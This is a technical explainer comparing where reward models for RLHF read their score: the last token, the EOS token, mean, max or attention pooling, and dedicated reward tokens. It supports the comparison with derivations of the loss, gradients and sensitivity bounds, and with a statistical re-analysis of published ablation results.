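# Where a reward model reads its score: the end-of-sequence token, pooled hidden states and dedicated reward tokens

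## How a reward model turns a response into one number

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, that estimates how much a person would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human demonstrations. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices. In the last stage, an algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen reference copy. The reward model does not change during this stage, so the policy is also trained toward its mistakes.

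Developers build reward models on top of pretrained language models because scoring a text takes broad command of language, as Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain in *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023). A language model computes a vector for every token of its input, which can mean thousands of vectors for a long response, but a reward model has to return a single number. Its designer must therefore choose which vector, or which mixture of vectors, to compute that number from.

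### Tokens, hidden states and the causal mask

Tokens are words or pieces of words. For example, the tokeniser used in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) splits "Been" into "Be" and "en". A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes a fixed-length list of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. The list has 4,096 entries in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model. From here on, "hidden state" means the final layer's version.

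Models that write text from left to right apply a causal mask, so the hidden state at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*. Without the mask, training a model to predict the next word would be pointless, because the vector used for the prediction could already contain information about that word. For scoring, the mask means that only the vector at the last position depends on the whole text. It also means that later text never changes an earlier vector, so the hidden state at the tenth token is the same whether the response stops there or continues for another five hundred. Encoder models, an older family, don't have this mask, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reward models of that kind take their score from a special classification token instead of the last one.

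### The scalar head

An ordinary language model ends in an output layer, the unembedding, which converts a hidden state into one number for each entry in the vocabulary and from those numbers into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a small linear one in its place, the procedure that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes. The new layer is the scalar head. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes it as

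r = w·h + b

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Huang and colleagues start w from small random values and take everything beneath it from their fine-tuned language model. Some designers prefer a slightly larger head: *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which scores several responses in one pass, uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them.

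The formula works on the hidden state at any position, so the head can produce a number at every token, including tokens in the middle of a word. Training determines which of those numbers, if any, are meaningful.

### The training loss

The usual training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, derives it in a few lines. Give each item a positive strength p, and let the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* be p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

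loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Huang and colleagues' largest reward model scored two summaries of the same Reddit post, giving −1.66 to one written by a person and −3.42 to one by their fine-tuned language model. The difference is 1.76, so the model's probability that an annotator would prefer the person's summary is σ(1.76), or about 0.85. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss would be 0.16 and training would barely change the model. If the annotator preferred the other summary, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.15, the loss would be 1.92 and training would give a much stronger push toward reversing the order.

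The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, so a score of −1.66 is neither good nor bad in itself. Huang and colleagues set a zero point after training by adjusting b until the human-written reference summaries average 0. A zero point like this becomes necessary once reinforcement learning code uses fixed penalties alongside the scores.

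In the standard recipe, as Nikulkov (2026) describes it in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, developers compute the loss only from the output at the final token of each response, usually the end-of-sequence token, and discard the outputs at all other positions. Training therefore never directly corrects the head's outputs at those other positions.

### The readouts

A readout is the rule for what the head scores. The example below compares the common readouts on the prompt "Capital of Peru?" and the response "It is Lima.", treating each word and punctuation mark as one token. An end-of-sequence token (EOS) closes the response, and two padding tokens (PAD) follow it. The head outputs are invented.

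| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Capital | of | Peru | ? | It | is | Lima | . | EOS | PAD | PAD |
| Head output | −3.0 | −3.2 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.0 | – | – |

With h_t for the hidden state at position *t* and a linear head, the readouts work out as follows.

| Readout | What the head scores | Positions used | Score |
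|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token | h at the last position that is not padding | 9 | 1.0 |
| EOS | h at the EOS token | 9 | 1.0 |
| Mean pooling over the response | the sum of h_t over the response, divided by the number of its tokens | 5 to 9 | −0.6 |
| Mean pooling over the whole sequence | the same average over every token that is not padding | 1 to 9 | −1.67 |
| Max pooling | a vector whose j-th entry is the largest j-th entry among the h_t | 5 to 9, or 1 to 9 | needs the full vectors |
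| Attention pooling | the sum of a_t·h_t, with weights a_t = exp(u·h_t) / Σ_s exp(u·h_s) and u learned | 5 to 9, or 1 to 9, unequally | 0.5, if the weights are 0.1 on "It", 0.5 on "Lima" and 0.4 on EOS |
| Dedicated reward token | h at a special token added to the text for scoring | the added token | depends on the added token |

The last-token and EOS readouts agree here only because the response ends with an EOS token. If the response were cut off after "Lima", the last-token readout would return 0.6, and the EOS readout would have no position to read.

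Code usually finds the last real token from the attention mask, a row of ones for real tokens and zeros for padding. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026), which applies the same readout to sentiment analysis, gives the token's position as the sum of the mask minus one, counting from zero. The mask in the example has nine ones, so the last real token is at position eight, which is the ninth token. The rule holds when the padding is on the right.

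The term "mean pooling" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which tokens are averaged. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), a reward model that blends several readouts, averages over the response tokens, but the mean-pooling baseline it is compared with averages over every non-padding token, including the prompt. In the example, the two averages differ by more than a point. With a linear head, scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the scores of the separate vectors, which is how the table gets −0.6 from five outputs. This holds only for linear heads, so it fails for a two-layer head.

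Max pooling takes each entry of the vector from whichever token has the largest value there, so the result may not match any single token's vector. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which used max pooling to detect themes in corporate reporting, the method keeps signals that appear in only a few tokens but is sensitive to outliers. Attention pooling is an extra step after the transformer's final layer, separate from its attention layers. It has its own learned weights u and can put nearly all the pooling weight on a single decisive word.

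A reward model can also read its score at a dedicated token added only for that purpose. The benchmark paper *ToolComp* (2025) places a special token after the completion and before EOS, and computes the loss on the head's output at that token. In the example, this token would occupy position 9 and push EOS to position 10. Because of the causal mask, the reward token's hidden state depends on the prompt and the entire visible response.

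### Where a response ends

Language models emit an end-of-sequence (EOS) token to mark the end of a response, and generation code stops there. Models learn to emit EOS from examples that end with it, so Huang and colleagues append it to every response in their training data.

Graphics processors handle sequences in rectangular batches, so code pads the shorter ones to a common length and uses the attention mask to exclude the padding from the computation. Huang and colleagues pad on the right, to 638 tokens, when they train the reward model. When the policy generates text, they pad the prompts on the left, to 512 tokens, because the model has to continue directly from the last real token of the prompt. The reward model therefore receives its inputs in two layouts, and code written for one can read the wrong token in the other.

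Generation also has a length limit. Huang and colleagues' policy always samples exactly 53 tokens, and their code then cuts the result at the first EOS and replaces what follows with padding. If there is no EOS, the response is unterminated and its last token is the 53rd. The text can be truncated again if the reward model's input also has a limit. Cheng and colleagues set theirs at 512 tokens and cut from the left, which removes the start of the prompt but keeps the end of the response, where their model reads its score.

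### What reinforcement learning does with the score

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for the last stage of RLHF, treats each generated token as a separate action and so needs a reward for each token, but the reward model gives only one score per response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes the standard solution, which gives the whole score R to the final token and subtracts a penalty of β·log(π/π_ref) from the reward of every token, including the final one. Here π is the probability that the policy gave the token, π_ref is its probability under the frozen reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the KL penalty. For the five response tokens of the example, with a score of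 1.0, β = 0.05 as in Huang and colleagues, and log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, the token rewards are −0.010, 0.005, −0.020, 0 and 0.995, so nearly all of the reward goes to the final token.

A separate value model assigns credit to earlier tokens by estimating the final reward from each partial response. It usually has the same architecture as the reward model, but it has a training target at every token. GRPO, a newer algorithm, has no value model. It gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how the response's score compares with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. With either method, the policy learns about a response's quality only through the single score that the reward model reads out.

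Accounts of PPO differ slightly on which token receives that number. The survey assigns it to the final token, whatever that token is, while *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) assigns it to the generation of EOS. These are the same if every response ends in EOS, which the literature mostly assumes. Nikulkov's notation takes the last response token to be EOS, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes complete sequences. During training, however, policies sometimes reach the length limit before generating EOS. If the reward model's loss applied only at EOS, Huang and colleagues call the score of such a response "undefined", although the code will still return a number.

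Nikulkov tested a standard reward model built on Qwen3 8B, an open language model. It picked the preferred response in 90.3% of test pairs when he read the score at the final token, but in only 52.0%, close to chance, when he read it halfway through each response. Half a response contains less evidence than a whole one, which explains part of the drop, but ordinary training also hadn't taught the head to use the evidence available at that point. After he added loss terms for the intermediate positions, the same base model reached 74.3% at the halfway point, with final-token accuracy unchanged. It is still unclear how much one readout improves on another when training and use read the score at the same position, and how much performance suffers when they don't.

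## What each reading position can know: arguments from the architecture

The causal mask lets the hidden state at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so a reward score can depend only on the tokens visible to the positions it is read from. Several consequences can be worked out by arithmetic, without training a model. They don't all favor the same readout, and fine-tuning can undo some of them.

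### Mean pooling averages the scores of unfinished responses

Take a response of T tokens and a linear head, and write s_t = w·h_t + b for the head's output at the response's token *t*. As in the earlier example, mean pooling over the response averages these outputs,

r_mean = (s_1 + … + s_T)/T

while the last-token readout gives s_T alone. Because of the mask, s_t is the score that the head would give if the response stopped at token *t*, so every term except the last scores a text without its ending.

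Suppose two 200-token responses share their first 195 tokens and differ in the last 5, where one gives a wrong final answer. The head outputs for the shared tokens cancel in the score difference. Suppose the head outputs 1 at each of the last five positions of the correct response and −2 at those of the wrong one. The last-token scores then differ by 3, so the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the correct response is 0.95. The mean-pooled scores differ by only 5 × 3/200 = 0.075, which gives a probability of 0.52. To restore a difference of 3, the head's outputs would have to differ by 120 at each of the five positions. Training can make the head's weights w larger, but this also magnifies the outputs at the other 195 positions, which rarely cancel in real data. If the wrong response reads slightly better and scores 0.1 higher at each of those positions, its mean rises by 0.0975, more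 than the 0.075 it loses for the wrong answer.

A decomposition in Nikulkov's paper gives the general rule. He splits the final score into increments d_t = s_t − s_(t−1), one per token, with d_1 = s_1, so that s_T is the sum of all the increments. Substituting them into the mean gives

r_mean = Σ_t d_t·(T − t + 1)/T

The last-token readout counts every increment in full. Mean pooling counts the first in full and each later one a little less, down to 1/T for the last. In a 200-token response, a change in score at token 10 keeps about 96% of its size, and a change at token 196 keeps 2.5%. For "It is Lima." in the earlier example, the increments are −2.0, −0.4, 3.0, −0.8 and 1.2, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the total is again −0.6. An early error can therefore have a strong effect on the mean-pooled score, provided that the later hidden states still reflect it. The weights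 depend on where the evidence falls, regardless of how much it matters.

Miao and colleagues describe the same effect as a signal being diluted by the long text before it. Their scoring heads are nonlinear, so the exact identity does not hold, but the averaged vector still moves by only 1/T of the total change in the hidden states. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaging did worse than the last token and offers a similar explanation, explicitly as speculation, that the average includes too much irrelevant information.

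Averaging was first used to fix a different problem, a bias towards longer texts. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learns a reward between 0 and 1 for every token and trains those rewards so that their aggregate agrees with preferences between whole texts. The method is adapted from imitation learning, which usually sums the rewards of the steps. That suits a robot that should keep walking as long as possible, but for text, a sum of positive rewards favours length. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each add up to 50 and score higher than sixty tokens at 0.7, which add up to 42, although the shorter text is better token for token. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this bias. The last-token readout doesn't sum over positions, so it doesn't have the bias. Yang and colleagues also proposed a soft maximum, because one key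 token can matter more than several mediocre ones.

Better intermediate scores would not fully fix mean pooling either. Nikulkov argues that the head's output at each token should equal the expected final score given the text so far. If a model did this exactly, its mean-pooled score would be the average of T forecasts of the final score, and only the last forecast would use the whole response. Low early forecasts would pull down the score of a response that began badly and recovered.

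### Prompt tokens make the average depend on length

Some implementations average over the prompt as well. The prompt comes first, so its hidden states are the same for both responses in a pair, and it is tempting to assume that they cancel. They cancel only when the responses are equally long. Let the prompt have P tokens with average score m_P, and let a response have T tokens with average score m. The whole-sequence mean is

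r = (P·m_P + T·m)/(P + T)

For two responses A and B of equal average quality m but different lengths, the difference is

r_A − r_B = P·(m_P − m)·(1/(P + T_A) − 1/(P + T_B))

If per-token scores average m_P = −3 over a 100-token prompt and m = 1 over each response, mean pooling over the prompt and response gives a 300-token response a score of 0 and a 100-token response a score of −1. The model would then assign a probability of 0.73 to the longer response being preferred, although both responses have the same average per-token score. If the prompt's average were above the responses', the shorter response would score higher. The effect disappears when m_P equals m, but nothing in the preference loss pushes them together.

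The loss trains the prompt's scores only through differences in length. Raising one prompt token's score by δ changes r_A − r_B by δ(1/(P + T_A) − 1/(P + T_B)), which is zero when the responses have the same length. When the preferred response is longer, gradient descent lowers the prompt's scores, and lower prompt scores favour longer responses in later pairs. A dataset whose annotators usually chose the longer response would therefore give the model a length bonus through the prompt's scores. A last-token reward model can also learn to favour length, but only through its final vector.

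Including the prompt in the mean also shrinks real differences between responses. If two responses each have T tokens and the prompt has P, the difference between their average scores is multiplied by T/(P + T). With a 1,000-token prompt and 200-token responses, a sixth of the difference remains. The mean-pooling baseline in Miao and colleagues' paper includes the prompt, so it has both problems.

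When two responses share a long opening, that opening behaves like an extension of the prompt. Its terms cancel in the score difference if the responses are equally long. Otherwise they leave a remainder that depends on the lengths, even when the mean covers only response tokens.

### Where the training signal goes

The readout also determines which hidden states the loss corrects directly. When the model gives probability *p* to the annotator's choice, the loss pushes the chosen response's score up with strength 1 − *p*, which is 0.15 in Huang and colleagues' example, where *p* was 0.85. Under last-token readout, the only final-layer vector that receives this push is the one at the last position, and it is pushed in the direction of w.

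When a reward model reads its score at the last token, the final layer's outputs at earlier tokens receive no gradient because they do not affect the score. In the final layer, the last position attends to the vectors that the layer below produced for earlier tokens. The loss therefore reaches earlier positions in the lower layers through attention and trains them to supply information that the last position can use. The head's output at an earlier token is a by-product of weights trained for another purpose, which fits the near-chance accuracy that Nikulkov measured halfway through responses.

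Under mean pooling, every response position receives the push divided by T, which is 0.00075 per position in the same example with 200 tokens. This signal is direct but weak. The loss also depends only on the sum of the outputs, so raising s_10 by 1 and lowering s_50 by 1 leaves it unchanged. A mean-pooled reward model therefore doesn't necessarily give meaningful scores to partial responses. Nikulkov makes this criticism of Yang and colleagues' method, which applies its loss to the outputs at all tokens but doesn't make neighbouring outputs consistent with one another.

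Attention pooling sits between these cases. Its gradient at position *t* is

a_t·w + a_t·(s_t − r)·u

where a_t is the pooling weight and *r* the pooled score. The first term trains the hidden state to score higher, and the second trains the pooling to put more weight on tokens that score above the average. A token with almost no weight gets almost no gradient, so a pooling layer that settles early on a few positions may take a long time to discover evidence elsewhere.

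### What changes at the end-of-sequence token

The hidden states at the last token and the EOS token can depend on very different things, but descriptions often treat the two readouts as the same. For example, the sample code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) selects the last non-padding token and labels it the EOS token in a comment.

If the prompt is "Name three prime numbers" and the response is "2, 3", the response is still correct at the token "3", because a third number may follow. It becomes wrong only at the EOS token, which ends the list one number short. In Nikulkov's terms, the score at the last word is an expectation over every way the text might continue, and at EOS only one possibility is left. The change in score from the last word to EOS therefore reflects whether the response should have stopped there.

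Omissions, abrupt endings and missing conclusions are faults only in a complete text, since a prefix could still be continued. Mean pooling can therefore register them in only the last of its T terms, which has a weight of 0.005 in a 200-token response, however severe the omission. A last-token readout can also miss these faults if it falls on an ordinary word. *You Only Judge Once*, which puts several responses into one sequence, reads each response except the last at the token just before the separator that follows it. The causal mask prevents that token's hidden state from depending on the separator, so unless the response contains its own end marker, the head scores a text that could still continue.

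There is some evidence that language models already gather information at closing tokens. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on text embeddings, includes attention maps in which the tokens that end sentences attend more to the preceding words than other tokens do. Its method therefore uses the hidden state of a sentence's final punctuation mark as a summary of the sentence. Preference training could build on the same tendency at EOS, but the maps cover only sentences and come from models without preference training.

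### The case against a single vector

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) treats the hidden state at the end token as the model's "preference representation", the vector that contains whatever the head will score. Everything relevant about a response, which may run to thousands of tokens, must therefore fit into one fixed-length vector. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proving that two different inputs can produce arbitrarily close final vectors at the last position. Their theorem compares a sequence with the same sequence whose last token is repeated once more, and it assumes that positional information fades with distance. As the sequence grows, the two vectors converge until low-precision arithmetic can't separate them.

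Barbero and colleagues also found the effect in practice. In Gemma 7B, an open language model, the vectors for two strings of about 50 ones, one a digit longer than the other, differed by close to machine precision. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart in a similar task. When asked for the last element of a long run of ones ending in a zero, Google's Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at around 300 elements. Ordinary preference pairs differ in far more than one repeated token, so the theorem has little bearing on them. It matters most for repetitive responses, where a reward model might be unable to tell a short loop from a long one. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes the collapse as affecting the last token disproportionately, but Barbero and colleagues' theorems cover only the last position and don't compare it with others.

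Their second result bounds how much the final vector can respond to a change in the input token at position *i*. The bound sums over all the paths information can take from that token to the last position, moving forward or staying in place at each layer. In a model with 32 layers, the last token has one such path, the token before it has 32, and the one before that has 528. Attention weights scale each path. The path count puts the latest tokens at a disadvantage, rather than the start of a long response. Barbero and colleagues attribute the relative ease of recalling final tokens to a preference for recent text that attention learns in training.

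Research on text embeddings, which are vectors whose distances reflect similarity of meaning, favors averaging over tokens, but its findings transfer poorly to reward models. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) lists mean and last-token pooling as the usual ways to extract an embedding from a language model, and *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging over generated tokens beats any single token. These embeddings come from models that nobody trained to put a summary at the last position, whereas preference training teaches a reward model to do so because the whole loss passes through that position.

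A last-token readout can learn something close to mean pooling. If the last position spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens in some layer, it computes an average of their vectors from the layer below. It is harder for a mean-pooled model to approximate a last-token readout. The model could learn outputs near zero at every position except EOS, but the score would still be divided by T, so the same EOS output would give a score closer to zero in a longer response.

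### Sensitivity bounds for the two readouts

Ding and colleagues extend Barbero and colleagues' bound to compare the readouts directly. For a sequence of *n* tokens, let v_i be the input vector of token *i*, y_j the final normalised hidden state at position *j*, and ȳ the average of all the y_j. Their Theorem A.3 states that

‖∂y_n/∂v_i‖ ≤ K·A_(n,i) for the last token

‖∂ȳ/∂v_i‖ ≤ (K/n)·Σ_j A_(j,i) for the mean

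The left-hand sides measure how strongly a small change in token *i* can move the vector that the head scores. K is a constant that depends on the model's layers and usually grows with depth. A is a matrix of mixing weights, the product of one matrix per layer. Each layer's matrix combines the attention weights with the residual connection, which carries a position's own vector upward. The entry A_(j,i) is the share of position *j*'s mixture that comes from token *i*. Each row adds up to 1, and the causal mask makes A_(j,i) zero when *i* comes after *j*. With a linear head, multiplying either bound by the length of w gives the corresponding bound for the score.

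The proof assumes that attention weights stay constant when the input changes, and that no normalisation layer or feed-forward block can magnify a change by more than a fixed factor. The first assumption is a serious limitation for reward models because a wrong token can draw attention to itself, an effect the proof leaves out.

A small example with four tokens and one layer shows what the bounds imply. The layer gives half its weight to the residual connection and half to attention, which is spread evenly over the tokens visible at each position. The bounds, in multiples of K, are as follows.

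| Input token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token readout | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Mean pooling | 0.385 | 0.260 | 0.198 | 0.156 | 1 |

The totals agree in general because every row of A adds up to 1. By this measure, the two readouts have the same total sensitivity but distribute it differently across the input tokens. Only the last position can attend to the last input token, so the mean's bound for that token is exactly 1/n of the last-token bound. This matches the 1/T weight on the final increment found earlier.

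Ding and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that mean pooling is more robust. They argue that a single entry A_(n,i) can shrink toward zero with depth, whereas the mean draws on a whole column. Their example is a limiting case from Barbero and colleagues in which every position ends up depending only on the first token. In that limit, however, the whole column for any later token is also zero, so both bounds vanish. Moreover, a larger upper bound doesn't show that the actual sensitivity is higher. Averaging did perform better by a wide margin in Ding and colleagues' retrieval tests, but the models had not been trained for the task.

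### What experiments should find

If these arguments hold, the last token should do best where the evidence comes late, as with a wrong final answer, and its advantage should grow with response length. Mean pooling should do relatively better on faults that appear early or recur throughout. Miao and colleagues likewise expect localised evidence to matter more in mathematics and code, and the whole text to matter more in safety and style. Omissions and premature endings should be hardest for mean pooling, and also for a last-token readout that reads the token before EOS.

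Averaging over the prompt should reduce accuracy mainly when prompts are long and responses differ in length. An experimenter can isolate this effect by comparing a whole-sequence mean with a response-only mean on the same pairs, and then on pairs whose responses are equally long, where the length-dependent term disappears. Testing only the whole-sequence mean can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of including the prompt.

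If the gradient argument is right, moving the reading position after training should do much more damage than training with a different readout from the start. The embedding results should also weaken with fine-tuning. Mean pooling should have its largest advantage when the language model stays frozen and only the head learns, because training then cannot change what information the last position collects. With full fine-tuning and enough preference data, the difference between the readouts should narrow, and on ordinary benchmarks it may be smaller than the variation from training data or random seed.

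## Experiments that compare the readouts

To compare readouts fairly, a researcher keeps the base model, preference data, loss and head the same, changes only which hidden states the head scores, and trains again. Published comparisons are mostly ablations, side experiments in which researchers swap one component of a larger system to measure how much it contributes. They usually include only one figure for each variant, so a difference of a point or two may be due only to the random seed.

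### Last token against mean when the language model also trains

Last-token readout and mean pooling can perform almost equally well when the language model is trained along with the head. *You Only Judge Once* tested both on Molmo2-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and video. The researchers trained it on 73,000 preference samples with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights and learns small matrices to add to them. Averaged over six benchmarks of image and video answers, last-token readout reached 64.8% accuracy and mean pooling 64.6%. Combining the hidden states of a response's first and last tokens gave lower accuracy, with 63.4% for concatenation, 63.3% for addition and 62.7% for subtraction. The first token could hardly have helped, since the causal mask lets its hidden state depend on only one token of the response.

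The design of the head made a bigger difference. With last-token readout, a two-layer head scored 64.8% with SiLU as the nonlinear function between its layers, 64.0% with ReLU, 63.8% with GeLU, 63.2% with SeLU and 60.5% with Tanh. A plain linear head scored 64.0%. Replacing SiLU with Tanh lowered the score by 4.3 points, about twenty times the gap between last-token readout and mean pooling.

That gap of 0.2 points is also well inside the sampling error. Three of the six benchmarks have only 240, 495 and 1,563 test items, and the error from these three alone gives the six-benchmark average a standard error of about 0.7 points. The two readouts share some of this error because they answer the same questions, but the result doesn't favour either. The researchers chose SiLU and the last token after seeing results on the same six benchmarks, which slightly inflates the scores of both choices.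 The setting is also unusual, because the responses share a sequence and the last token of a later response can reflect a comparison with the earlier ones. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't make that comparison.

Miao and colleagues ran the comparison on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each model with LoRA on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and gave both readouts the same nonlinear head. Their main test was RM-Bench, which has about 1,330 prompts. Each prompt comes with three good and three bad responses, written in a concise style, a detailed plain style and a detailed style with markdown formatting. Pairing every good response with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

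On Qwen3-8B, mean pooling and last-token readout both scored 67.3%. On Qwen3-4B, mean pooling scored 69.4% and last-token readout scored 67.6%. On Phi-3.5-mini, mean pooling scored 59.9% and last-token readout scored 34.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On safety prompts, the last-token version of Phi-3.5-mini was right only 27.5% of the time. Something went wrong in that training run, so its result is little evidence of how well last-token readout works when training succeeds. Last-token readout may fail more easily on small models, but one run can't establish that.

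The baselines partly support Miao and colleagues' premise that the last token suits mathematics and averaging suits safety. Mean pooling scored higher than last-token readout on safety for all three base models, by 5.0 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B. On RM-Bench mathematics, the last token scored 0.6 points higher on Qwen3-8B and 0.4 lower on Qwen3-4B, which is effectively a tie. The differences between whole reward models were larger. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which uses a different base model and was trained on about twice as many pairs, scored 95.7% on safety, 13 points above the better of the two readouts on Qwen3-8B.

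The readouts differ most clearly in how style affects their accuracy. RM-Bench calls a comparison easy when the good response is the more elaborate one and hard when it is the plainer one, so a reward model that scores elaborate text higher does well on easy comparisons and badly on hard ones. On Qwen3-8B, last-token readout scored 93.1% on easy comparisons and 34.8% on hard ones, while mean pooling scored 86.0% and 43.6%. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, with hard accuracy rising from 35.0% to 41.4% under mean pooling. When both responses had the same style, mean pooling was 1.0 point better on Qwen3-4B and 1.7 points worse on Qwen3-8B.

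Mean pooling may have reduced the bias toward elaborate text by accident. The baseline's average includes the prompt's tokens, so it depends on the response's length, and elaborate responses are usually longer. If the prompt's tokens had higher scores than the response's, a longer response would lower the average, which would offset some of the preference for elaborate text.

### How many test pairs separate the readouts

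Miao and colleagues' other benchmark, JudgeBench, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. They appear to have used the part with 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o. The percentages they report fit subsets of 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding pairs, and weighting by these sizes reproduces the overall scores. We can therefore calculate how many pairs each model ranked correctly.

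| Base model | Readout | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 70 | 46 | 16 | 19 | 151 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 83 | 50 | 35 | 18 | 186 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 87 | 56 | 36 | 22 | 201 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 88 | 61 | 43 | 26 | 218 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 87 | 64 | 39 | 34 | 224 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 95 | 57 | 45 | 34 | 231 |
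| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 95 | 53 | 44 | 29 | 221 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 85 | 63 | 43 | 31 | 222 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 90 | 63 | 45 | 33 | 231 |

On Qwen3-8B, last-token readout and mean pooling differ by one pair. On Qwen3-4B, mean pooling leads in coding by only eight pairs (81.0% against 61.9%), and the last token leads in mathematics by four (76.8% against 69.6%).

Two models' accuracies differ only because of the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. If neither model is better, each of these pairs is like a coin toss, and with D of them the difference between the models' numbers of correct pairs has a standard deviation of √D. For Qwen3-4B, the subset counts imply at least 1 + 3 + 4 + 8 = 16 such pairs between the last-token and mean readouts, so the standard deviation is at least 4 and the mean's lead of 6 pairs is at most 1.5 standard deviations. Separately trained models normally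 disagree on more pairs than this minimum, and with 60 such pairs the lead would be about 0.8 standard deviations, so chance could easily explain it.

This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions. Retraining the model from a different random seed adds more variation, and Miao and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals. One discrepancy in their paper suggests that this variation can be large. For last-token pooling on a compact model, evidently Phi-3.5-mini, they report 55.1% on JudgeBench in the text but 43.1% in the results table. If both figures describe the same set-up, they differ by 42 pairs, seven times the largest gap between last-token and mean pooling on the Qwen3 models.

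### The last word against the EOS token

Cheng and colleagues compared the last token of the text with the EOS token that follows it, a distinction that most comparisons ignore. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, on about 91,000 pairs of responses that annotators had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested it on held-out pairs of both kinds and on two other preference datasets, and published the results as training curves. Reading the score from the last token before EOS gave the highest accuracy on every test set. Accuracy was clearly lower with EOS and lowest with max pooling. In their main experiments, which used last-token readout, the final model reached 73.0% accuracy on helpfulness and 72.5% on harmlessness.

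The architecture would lead one to expect the opposite, since the EOS position can draw on everything that the last word's position can. The model must therefore have made poor use of the information at the EOS position. Cheng and colleagues suggest that LLaMA never saw an EOS token in pretraining and could not learn a good representation of it from fewer than 200,000 preference examples.

The mechanism is plausible because attention at each position starts from the token's own input vector, which determines what information is drawn from the earlier text. If pretraining never adjusted the EOS vector, attention at the EOS position initially isn't directed at any particular information.

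The number of examples is a weaker explanation, because every response in the training data ends with an EOS token. The 91,000 pairs contain about 182,000 of them, and few other tokens are likely to have been the direct source of the score as often. The size of the updates may matter more. Cheng and colleagues trained for one pass over the data with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000001, which makes about 1,400 steps. Optimisers of the Adam family, which are usual for this kind of training, move a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. No weight could therefore have moved by much more than 0.0014 in the whole run, which leaves little room to change how the model represents an unfamiliar token.

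If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear in a base model that has already learned to use EOS. Cheng and colleagues could have tested this on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations, but they compared readouts only on LLaMA. Nikulkov's Qwen3 8B reward model offers indirect support, since it was accurate when he read its score at the final token, normally EOS. But he didn't compare EOS with the word before it, so his result shows only that an EOS readout can work well. The LLaMA result is weak evidence against reading the score at EOS in a current model that has learned to end its responses with that token.

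Max pooling may have failed for a simpler reason. Cheng and colleagues took the maximum over all hidden states, which would include those of the prompt. When an entry's largest value falls in the prompt, the pooled entry is the same for both responses and can't help distinguish them. This happens more often with long prompts.

### Attention pooling and mixtures of readouts

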